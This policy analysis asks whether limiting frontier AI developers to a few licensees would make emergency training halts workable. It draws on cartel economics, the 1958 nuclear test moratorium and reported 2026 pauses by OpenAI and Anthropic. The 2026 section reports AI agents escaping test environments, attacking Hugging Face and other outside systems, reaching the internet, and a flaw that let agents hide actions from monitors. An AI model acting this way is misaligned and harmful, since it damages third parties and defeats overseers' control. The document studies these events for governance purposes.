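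That country also has reason to hesitate, because its rival would destroy its data centres in return. Suppose that letting the rival continue has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with damage D, and that using the switch would prevent it. If losing its own data centres would do the country harm C, it should use the switch only if p × D is greater than C. For a catastrophe 100 times as harmful as losing the data centres, p has to be above 1 percent. Officials with an ambiguous test result might disagree about whether the risk was 0.1 percent or 5 percent. As the economy came to depend more on AI, C would rise, and unless D rose with it, officials would need stronger evidence before acting.

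*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that no signal shows an AI project has become dangerous in the way that radar can show an enemy has launched nuclear missiles. A country might also use the switch for another purpose. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' data centres.

The critique also finds that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the plan, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten each other until they reach a deal. Of the five steps of a halt, the plan covers stopping and checking at length but includes very little about what triggers an order or who gives it.

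One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He thought even a loosely organised agreement would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but such an agreement would not provide a way to order a two-week pause after an accident. A licensing authority could suspend one permit or all of them, and restore them later without destroying anything.

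A regulator can write the triggers into permits within one country, but the United States and China would still have to agree on them, and someone would have to decide whether one had occurred. According to the critique, a procedure acceptable to one country would tend to be unacceptable to the other, and licences would not remove that problem.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives another reason why the number of developers matters. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to holding back a fire while filling the city with dry wood. If control failed, AI could improve perhaps ten times faster than it would have without the delay. Chips are only part of the danger, because a country leaving the agreement could immediately use every published method that the agreement had banned. More companies and countries would also have the means to race. *Introduction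 for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that the plan addresses the worry about accumulated compute through mutually assured compute destruction. The number of developers matters little if the switches work, but if they fail, Plan A has more developers to stop than a closed tier would.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

A less destructive brake would let chips run existing models but not train new ones. Running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, is called inference. A company limited to inference could keep serving customers and earning money during a halt.

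The simplest version needs no new hardware. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests the government could require frontier developers to use their compute only for outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. Auditors with the access of a senior employee would check compliance. The group thinks the United States could slow its frontier developers today with almost no preparation. It also likes that compute limits apply to every frontier developer equally, so a government could not easily use them to punish one company.

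A developer could get around such a rule by stockpiling training data before the pause, or by having a friendly customer use its models to produce more and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Engineers could still reduce the computing power needed to run models, which would leave more for training once the pause ended.

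Special equipment could do some of the auditors' work by confirming that a data centre is running only inference. Plan A's opening pause would probably depend on this. Astral Codex Ten expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

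A hardwired pause would put the restriction in the chip itself. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, whereas a small group of chips can run a finished model on its own. Chips with very slow connections outside their small group could run finished models for customers but would be almost useless for a large training run. A manufacturer could go further and build one finished model's parameters permanently into the circuits, so the chip could run nothing else.

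With chips like these, nobody would need to order a halt or trust a company to obey, and the number of developers would not matter. But the chips would suit a long ban better than an emergency pause. Data centres would first have to replace the general-purpose chips they already own, which a government could not arrange in the week after an accident. If the danger passed, developers could not start training again until they obtained different chips.

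Inspectors would also have to find the old chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors missed 1.5 percent, 300,000 would remain hidden, several times as many as a large training run needs. Software controls have a similar weakness, because an owner with hidden chips could decline to install the update.

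Ending training would not stop all progress either. *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* argues that people could still use existing models to invent better tools and better ways of combining AI with them. A regulator would still need to watch how developers used their chips, which again favours having few developers. Supervised sites would also be sensible places to install the new equipment first. Most of these hardware brakes could therefore strengthen a licensing scheme, although good ones would weaken the case for limiting the number of licences.

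### Whether a single project would be willing to pause

Other critics of a closed tier accept that fewer projects would be easier to control but doubt that the people in charge would want to stop. Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares the extreme case, a single Western project, with several projects, so its conclusions apply only partly to a tier with three or more licensees.

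They see one way that merging the projects could help with a pause. Combining the West's chips might give the United States a larger lead over China, which would let it pause for longer before China catches up. Merging would also remove competition between Western companies, although teams within the project might still compete.

But China might respond by combining its own projects, which could leave the lead unchanged or reduce it. The merger could also make a pause harder, because American politicians who created the project to beat China would struggle to explain why it should stop at the crucial time, even with a comfortable lead. Hadshar and Davidson offer this as a possibility and give no historical case or model to show how likely it is.

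Fewer outsiders would also be able to check a single project. Competing companies employ people who understand frontier training and have a reason to expose one another's misconduct. If the only project claimed to have stopped, few outside experts could dispute it. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the power that merging would give to the project and the government behind it. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but they are very uncertain. They think governments could probably regulate the worst effects of competition between several projects.

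Defenders of licensing can accept much of this. Several licensees could watch one another in a way that the staff of a single project could not, which is a reason to prefer three or five developers to one. A scheme that included Chinese developers would also make it harder to argue that stopping meant losing to China. A purely American scheme would not, and if its supporters defended it as the way to win the race, they could find a pause as hard to justify for three companies as for one.

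## Whether fewer parties find it easier to stop together

Suppose several developers have agreed to halt training and no authority can enforce the agreement. Every month, each has to decide whether to keep to it or secretly resume training. Economists have studied a similar decision in cartels, groups of companies that agree to limit output or keep prices high. The members do better if everyone keeps the agreement than if nobody does, but any one of them would do better still by breaking it alone. In theory, a small group should find such an agreement easier to keep.

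### Patience, numbers and detection

Suppose n equal developers share a value V each month as long as they all pause training, so each gets V/n. V might be the income from existing models, without the expense of racing to replace them. A developer that secretly resumes training takes all of V until the others find out. The others then go back to racing, and the defector gets nothing after that.

How much this threat matters depends on the discount factor, d, the weight a developer gives to next month's gains compared with this month's. With d at 0.9, $100 next month counts for as much as $90 now. Staying stopped indefinitely is therefore worth V/n × (1 + d + d² + …), or V/(n(1 − d)). If the others discover a breach after one month, cheating is worth V. Restraint lasts only if V/(n(1 − d)) is at least V, which simplifies to d ≥ 1 − 1/n. Three developers need a discount factor of at least 0.67,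 and ten need 0.90. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) explain in *What Determines Cartel Success?* that adding members shrinks each one's share of the joint profit but doesn't change the gain from cheating.

If cheating takes L months to discover, the cheat collects V in each of those months, which is worth V(1 − d^L)/(1 − d) in total. The condition for restraint to last becomes d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table gives the lowest monthly discount factor d that satisfies it.

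| Developers | Detection lag of one month | Detection lag of six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Three developers with a six-month detection lag need more patience to sustain a halt (0.93) than ten with a one-month lag (0.90). At any given level of patience, a group of three can tolerate a lag about four times as long as a group of ten can. A regulator could get the same benefit by keeping all ten developers and detecting breaches about four times as fast.

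Developers with ordinary commercial patience would meet most of these conditions. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.992, and at that level even ten developers could tolerate a lag of 13 months. But d also has to include the chance that the halt lasts another month, since a developer has little reason to protect an agreement it expects to collapse.

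This gives a small group a second advantage. Suppose each developer thinks that every other one has a 1 percent chance of leaving the halt in any month, and that a single departure would end everyone's gains. A developer in a group of three faces that risk from two others, while one in a group of ten faces it from nine. With the same 10 percent annual discounting, the group of three could tolerate a detection lag of about 14 months, but the group of ten could tolerate only about one month. The 1 percent figure is invented, and real departures would probably influence one another. Still, the larger benefit of a small group may be that its members expect the halt to last.

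The calculation also assumes that nobody knows when the halt will end. If all the developers may resume training on 1 June, one that cheats in May loses nothing later, because the others will resume then anyway. None of them can then count on restraint in May, so they have no reason for restraint in April either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first day. People in experiments often cooperate until near the end anyway, but a conditional halt with an uncertain end date still has an advantage here over a pause of exactly 90 days.

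### When one lead decides the race

A developer that cheats on a halt may be able to keep what it gains, whereas a cartel member that cheats earns extra money for only a few months, until the others cut their prices. If the developer finishes a model far better than anyone else's and uses it for research, its rivals might never catch up, even if they all resume training the day they find out. They would then be unable to punish the cheating, and cooperation in a repeated game depends on the threat of punishment.

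A simpler calculation fits this case better. Suppose a lasting halt is worth W in total, split equally among n developers. A developer that cheats gets all of W if it finishes a decisive model before the others find out, and nothing if they find out first. If its chance of finishing in time is q, cheating is worth qW on average and staying stopped is worth W/n, so the halt lasts only if q is no more than 1/n. That limit is about 33 percent with three developers and 10 percent with ten.

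If the decisive model were worth ten times as much as the halt, those limits would fall to about 3 percent for three developers and 1 percent for ten. Three developers would still be better than ten, but in either case inspectors would have to be almost certain to find a run before it finished. However few developers there were, detection would have to take less time than the run.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model an AI race with one permanent winner. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success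 at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if that team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

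In this model, more teams make a disaster more likely because each is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the effects of its own carelessness. But the number of teams appears in the formula only multiplied by their enmity, so three teams with an enmity of 1 are exactly as dangerous as six with an enmity of 0.5. A licensing scheme that replaced six companies on fairly good terms with three hostile national champions would therefore not reduce the risk.

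Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. The next table shows the results of their formulas for e = 1 and μ = 4. At that setting, the largest possible capability gap between teams is four times what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, three teams | Chance of disaster, ten teams |
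|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 11% | 64% |
| Everyone's capability | 32% | 65% |

The percentages depend entirely on the model's settings, but fewer teams are safer under most of them. More teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

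The teams in this model choose how careful to be while racing but can't stop, so the result is a reason to want fewer developers if a halt fails or never happens. It doesn't show that three developers would agree to a halt more readily than ten. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge, whereas a cap on licences would exclude some of them. If the excluded teams carried on in secret, the number of teams racing would stay the same.

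The finding about information concerns knowledge of how capable each team is, so it need not count against inspections. An inspector checking a halt needs to know only whether anyone is training. Belfield's cryptographic challenges to chips, for example, would shorten the detection lag without telling a trailing developer how close it is to the leader.

### Experiments with two to five firms

Economists can vary the number of parties directly in laboratory experiments, usually by having each participant run an imaginary firm and decide how much to produce. The price falls as total production rises, so the group earns most if everyone holds back, but each participant can earn more by producing extra. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, ran this experiment with groups of two to five. Some pairs managed to hold back together, but the groups of four and five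 never did, and typically produced at least as much as self-interested firms would in theory.

Later experiments mostly had similar results. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let groups play for 1,200 rounds to see whether larger groups just needed more time to learn. Pairs slowly began to collude, but no group of four did so permanently. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports, in its review of earlier work, that Fonseca and colleagues found in 2018 that groups held back more as their size fell from six to four, and again from four to two.

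The evidence is less clear for three firms, perhaps the most interesting number for a licensed tier. According to the same review, Fouraker and Siegel found in 1963 that two firms colluded only slightly more than three. When Waichman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2014, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among participants who were managers.

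Taken at face value, these results are discouraging for the five frontier developers in the United States, and more so for a group that also includes Chinese developers. But several of the clearest comparisons come from experiments in which participants could not talk to one another, whereas licensees would have a written agreement, a regulator and a way to contact each other. The experiments are good evidence that a small group finds it easier to hold back without any arrangement, but much weaker evidence about an organized halt.

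### How long cartels last

Cartels are explicit agreements to coordinate, and their history gives less support to the idea that fewer parties cooperate more easily. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow survey, the average cartel lasted about five years, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. Four of the studies tested whether the number of members affected how long a cartel lasted. Two found that cartels with more members lasted longer, one found the opposite, and one found no clear pattern.

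Richard Posner looked at American price-fixing cases and found that 52 percent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. He had only 28 larger cartels, so the difference could easily be chance. Three studies agreed more clearly that cartels last longer when their members control more of the market. This suggests that, for a halt, including nearly every frontier developer matters more than keeping the number of licensed developers small.

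These results don't refute the theory, because the samples are unusual. Two or three companies may keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and so never appear in a study of cartels. Prosecutors may find large conspiracies more easily than small ones. A successful cartel may also end up with more members because its high prices keep weaker companies in business.

Large cartels also tended to have outside help. Among the international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, Levenstein and Suslow found that trade associations or governments played a key role whenever there were more than about half a dozen members. In Europe's cartonboard cartel, most companies regularly reported their orders, production and sales to Fides, a Zurich firm that added up the figures and sent back the totals. Citric acid makers exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that had exceeded its quota at the end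 of the year had to buy from one that had sold less than its quota.

Such arrangements play roughly the same role in a cartel that a regulator or shared auditor would play in a halt. They may explain how large groups overcame the disadvantage that the theory predicts. If so, a halt among ten developers with a competent inspectorate could be easier to maintain than one among three developers that relied on trust.

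Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The average cartel had 7.4 members and lasted 8.1 years. Antitrust action ended almost 80 percent of them, and only six broke up mainly because of cheating. Cartels that had agreed how to compensate members when sales differed from the plan were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, perhaps because cartels only need to punish members when they are already in trouble.

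The threat of punishment can still deter parties from breaking an agreement. For years, the American company Dow kept out of markets that its bromine agreement reserved for German producers. Dow began selling in those markets when war prevented the Germans from exporting, and therefore from retaliating.

The evidence that impatience breaks up cartels is mixed. In the sample of 81, companies close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding, but changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect on otherwise stable cartels. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow's later study of more than 500 American cartels, found that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high. A halt among three developers might therefore be fragile if one was running out of money.

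Cartels can survive a fair amount of cheating, but a training halt may not. In the American sugar industry, companies mostly ignored small violations or matched them. If one hidden training run can produce a decisive lead, developers can't tolerate cheating in this way, and the long lives of cartels would lead us to overestimate how long a halt would last. Cartels are a much better guide if the lead from a single run is modest and temporary.

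### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1958 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had nuclear weapons. All three faced public alarm about radioactive fallout, and each wanted to keep improving its bombs if the others did. That summer, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and designed an international network of roughly 170 monitoring stations to detect tests, but the network was never built.

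The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons when treaty negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union exploded two more devices in the first days of November and then stopped too. The parties were governments rather than companies, but each faced the same choice as AI developers between restraint and a head start. They stopped without a treaty or inspectors on one another's territory. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, but he promised to give notice first.

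France had not joined the testing moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still did not test during this period. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a device two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States tested underground within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

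Small numbers may help explain why such a loose arrangement lasted almost three years. Britain worked so closely with the United States that there were effectively only two sides, the easiest case in both the repeated game and the experiments. Leaving France out kept the group small but gave the Soviet Union a grievance, and the Soviet announcement listed French tests among its reasons. But the Soviet Union had tolerated those tests for 18 months, so the Berlin crisis and the wishes of Soviet weapons designers were probably more important.

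The moratorium ended when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. Even without the announcement, aircraft could have collected debris from a large atmospheric explosion within days. But the Americans had missed the preparations. A series of more than 50 tests takes months to organize, and the Soviet Union had done much of that work while the moratorium was still in force. President Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

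Weapons designers could also keep working below the level that anyone monitored. During the moratorium, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran dozens of experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy. American officials did not count these experiments as tests.

The next agreement gives a better idea of what monitoring contributed. In August 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from a distance. It left out underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since, but all of them kept testing underground for decades.

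The number of parties can't explain this difference, because it was three in both cases. Ease of detection explains much of it. Public anger about fallout also helped, and so did governments' ability to accept the ban and still develop new weapons by testing underground.

Frontier training falls between the two kinds of test. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Even on-site inspectors might not notice a licensee using the halt to prepare its data, code and staff for a large run that would start the day it left the halt.

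## Whether developers stop when ordered or asked

AI companies stopped or delayed work on frontier models at least five times between June and November 2026. The US government ordered one stop and requested another, and the companies chose the rest themselves. None of the companies held a licence to train, so the cases show how frontier developers behave when no licence requires them to stop. Two of the stops concerned reinforcement learning, the phase after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and its developers adjust it towards whatever scored well.

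| Stop | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to Anthropic | 12 to 30 June | Customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access to other models | The Commerce Department |
| Request to OpenAI | Late June | Full public launch of GPT-5.6 | Access for a few vetted partners | OpenAI, at least formally |
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI |
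| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay | November to January or later | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research | Anthropic |

### The order and the request in June

On 12 June, a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer because that was the only way it could be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

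The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that they heard about it from Amazon, which also trains its own models. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed, but warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

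Anthropic and the government negotiated while the models were off. On 26 June, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, CNA reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no statute required developers to get approval.

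This is the best evidence from 2026 that a frontier developer will obey an order it considers wrong. Anthropic announced its compliance the same day and lost sales of its best models for more than two weeks. But the order cut off access to the models without stopping training. An export control limits who may receive a technology, so Anthropic's American staff could keep training a successor. At most, the ban on foreign employees using the two models slowed some research.

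An order to stop training would also have been harder to check. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 and could see that it was gone, but only Anthropic's staff and perhaps its cloud suppliers would have noticed if a training run continued. Anthropic also had good reasons to comply, since breaking export controls can be a crime and the company called the order a misunderstanding that it hoped to clear up quickly. Developers would find it much harder to comply with a halt that had no end in sight.

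Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. Officials were probably stretching an export law because they had no law about dangerous models. Anthropic complained partly about this, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. A permit that listed the triggers in advance would partly address that complaint, though the company's lawyers could also dispute its wording.

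In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners the government had approved. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch. According to Gold, the company said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The order against Anthropic was still at least partly in force when OpenAI responded, so OpenAI knew what might follow a refusal. One granted request is also weak evidence of how often developers agree to such requests. If a company had quietly refused, neither it nor the White House would have had much reason to announce it.

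### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services.

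OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any work that involved executing code or using tools with possible internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could restart. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. When it announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, an unreleased model that it thought might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Smaller training runs continued.

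OpenAI's managers wanted to stop and had full access to their systems, but they needed weeks to work out which activities were safe to resume. Officials drafting a halt order from outside would find this much harder. This supports defining the scope of a halt in a permit before a halt is needed.

OpenAI also introduced a rule for future alarms. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would not do. The monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of that used to run the models it covers. A regulator could copy the rule into a permit almost word for word, but it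 would want its own inspectors to see the alarms, because OpenAI's teams currently judge their own work.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

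OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a rival had promised to stay stopped for as long as OpenAI did, and had relied on OpenAI's own announcements, it would have learned of the restart 22 days after it happened, twice as long as the pause itself. OpenAI had made no such bargain and owed nobody prompt notice. Outside checks were also incomplete. The day before the disclosure, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses found in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

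OpenAI stopped a release that autumn too, halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted proactively, without a credible concern that an incident had occurred. Anthropic used the delay to make the weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

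*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. His view has some support. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost work means as much lost progress as twelve weeks would have meant in 2025.

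But the company kept working during the six weeks, improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Its stated purpose was better alignment, but cleaner data and better tasks may well make the delayed run more productive too. The company's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If a company produced a new frontier model every four months and could make no progress until it was allowed to use the latest one, a 14-day wait would add about 12 percent to each cycle, while 60 to 90 days would add 50 to 75 percent. The real slowdown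 would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

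### What rivals did in the meantime

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was going faster.

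Anthropic may have been right about its own models, since its situation might have differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI had just had a serious accident, and its new model had alarming abilities. But without a common standard, neither company could tell whether the other was being reckless or had less to fix.

A permit that required a pause whenever a model attacked an outside system would have stopped four of the five US frontier developers within a few months. According to KTVU's list of incidents, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between late July and mid-September that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. But the pauses would have depended on prompt reporting. Google's break-ins happened in May, and the company disclosed them in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

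In a post on 30 November, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories followed comparable standards, and said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, 2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that slow its competitors, but the complaint is fair, because by then it had paused twice and nothing obliged anyone else to do the same.

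Many of the people who train these models want their governments to step in. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter requesting government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the AI Futures Project. They asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate halt. Some of those who signed went further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an AI "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that companies had to coordinate to survive. Signing a letter is much easier than stopping work, but a government that ordered a halt could expect some cooperation from inside the companies, including reports of breaches.

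### What Amodei and Altman propose

The heads of the two companies that paused want some outside control over the pace of AI development, but neither has asked for a general halt.

In September, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as banking supervisors work inside large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

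Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. If both views are right, a short emergency pause would provide only a fraction of the time he wants.

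In his November essay, Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is a much weaker objection to a halt that includes China than to a halt in one country, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Mowshowitz is also unimpressed by the promise to stop, because Amodei never explains how Anthropic would find out that it could no longer build AI safely. This matters for licensing because a company that sincerely intends to stop when the danger becomes too great may set that point much later than a regulator would.

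Amodei writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His proposed law would require developers to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testing organisations that they license, would examine the models. Regulators could block both training and release if they judged the risk unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

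This law would neither require developers to get a permit nor limit how many there could be. But the power to block a run is the most important power a licensing authority would have in an emergency.

Mowshowitz doubts that the checks would have much force. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He also says that laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Licensing inspectors would meet the same resistance, though a regulator could threaten to suspend a company's licence.

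Altman's position changed over the year. After the Hugging Face attack, he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that he told his staff in September that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with several other laboratories, but that some might not agree. His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until there were shared safety standards across companies.

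On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the correct next words in a passage, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and better models score lower.

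Engineers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so a rule based on it could stop a run partway through instead of relying on a forecast made before the run began. Rivals would first have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on, and on how to split it into words or tokens. The larger problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Both of OpenAI's pauses concerned reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone might have missed the models that worried the company. OpenAI says that other tests should accompany the measure.

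Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal covers part of the trigger and the restart, but not the order to stop or the checking.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree to stop

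A company that stops training on its own has no antitrust problem, but it may be breaking the law if it agrees with a competitor that both will stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements between competitors to produce less are among the most suspect.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict output is illegal *per se*, meaning the court does not consider its benefits. Holland & Knight think a court could put a pacing agreement in this category, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. They expect judges to treat companies more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable, but that arrangement would not be a halt.

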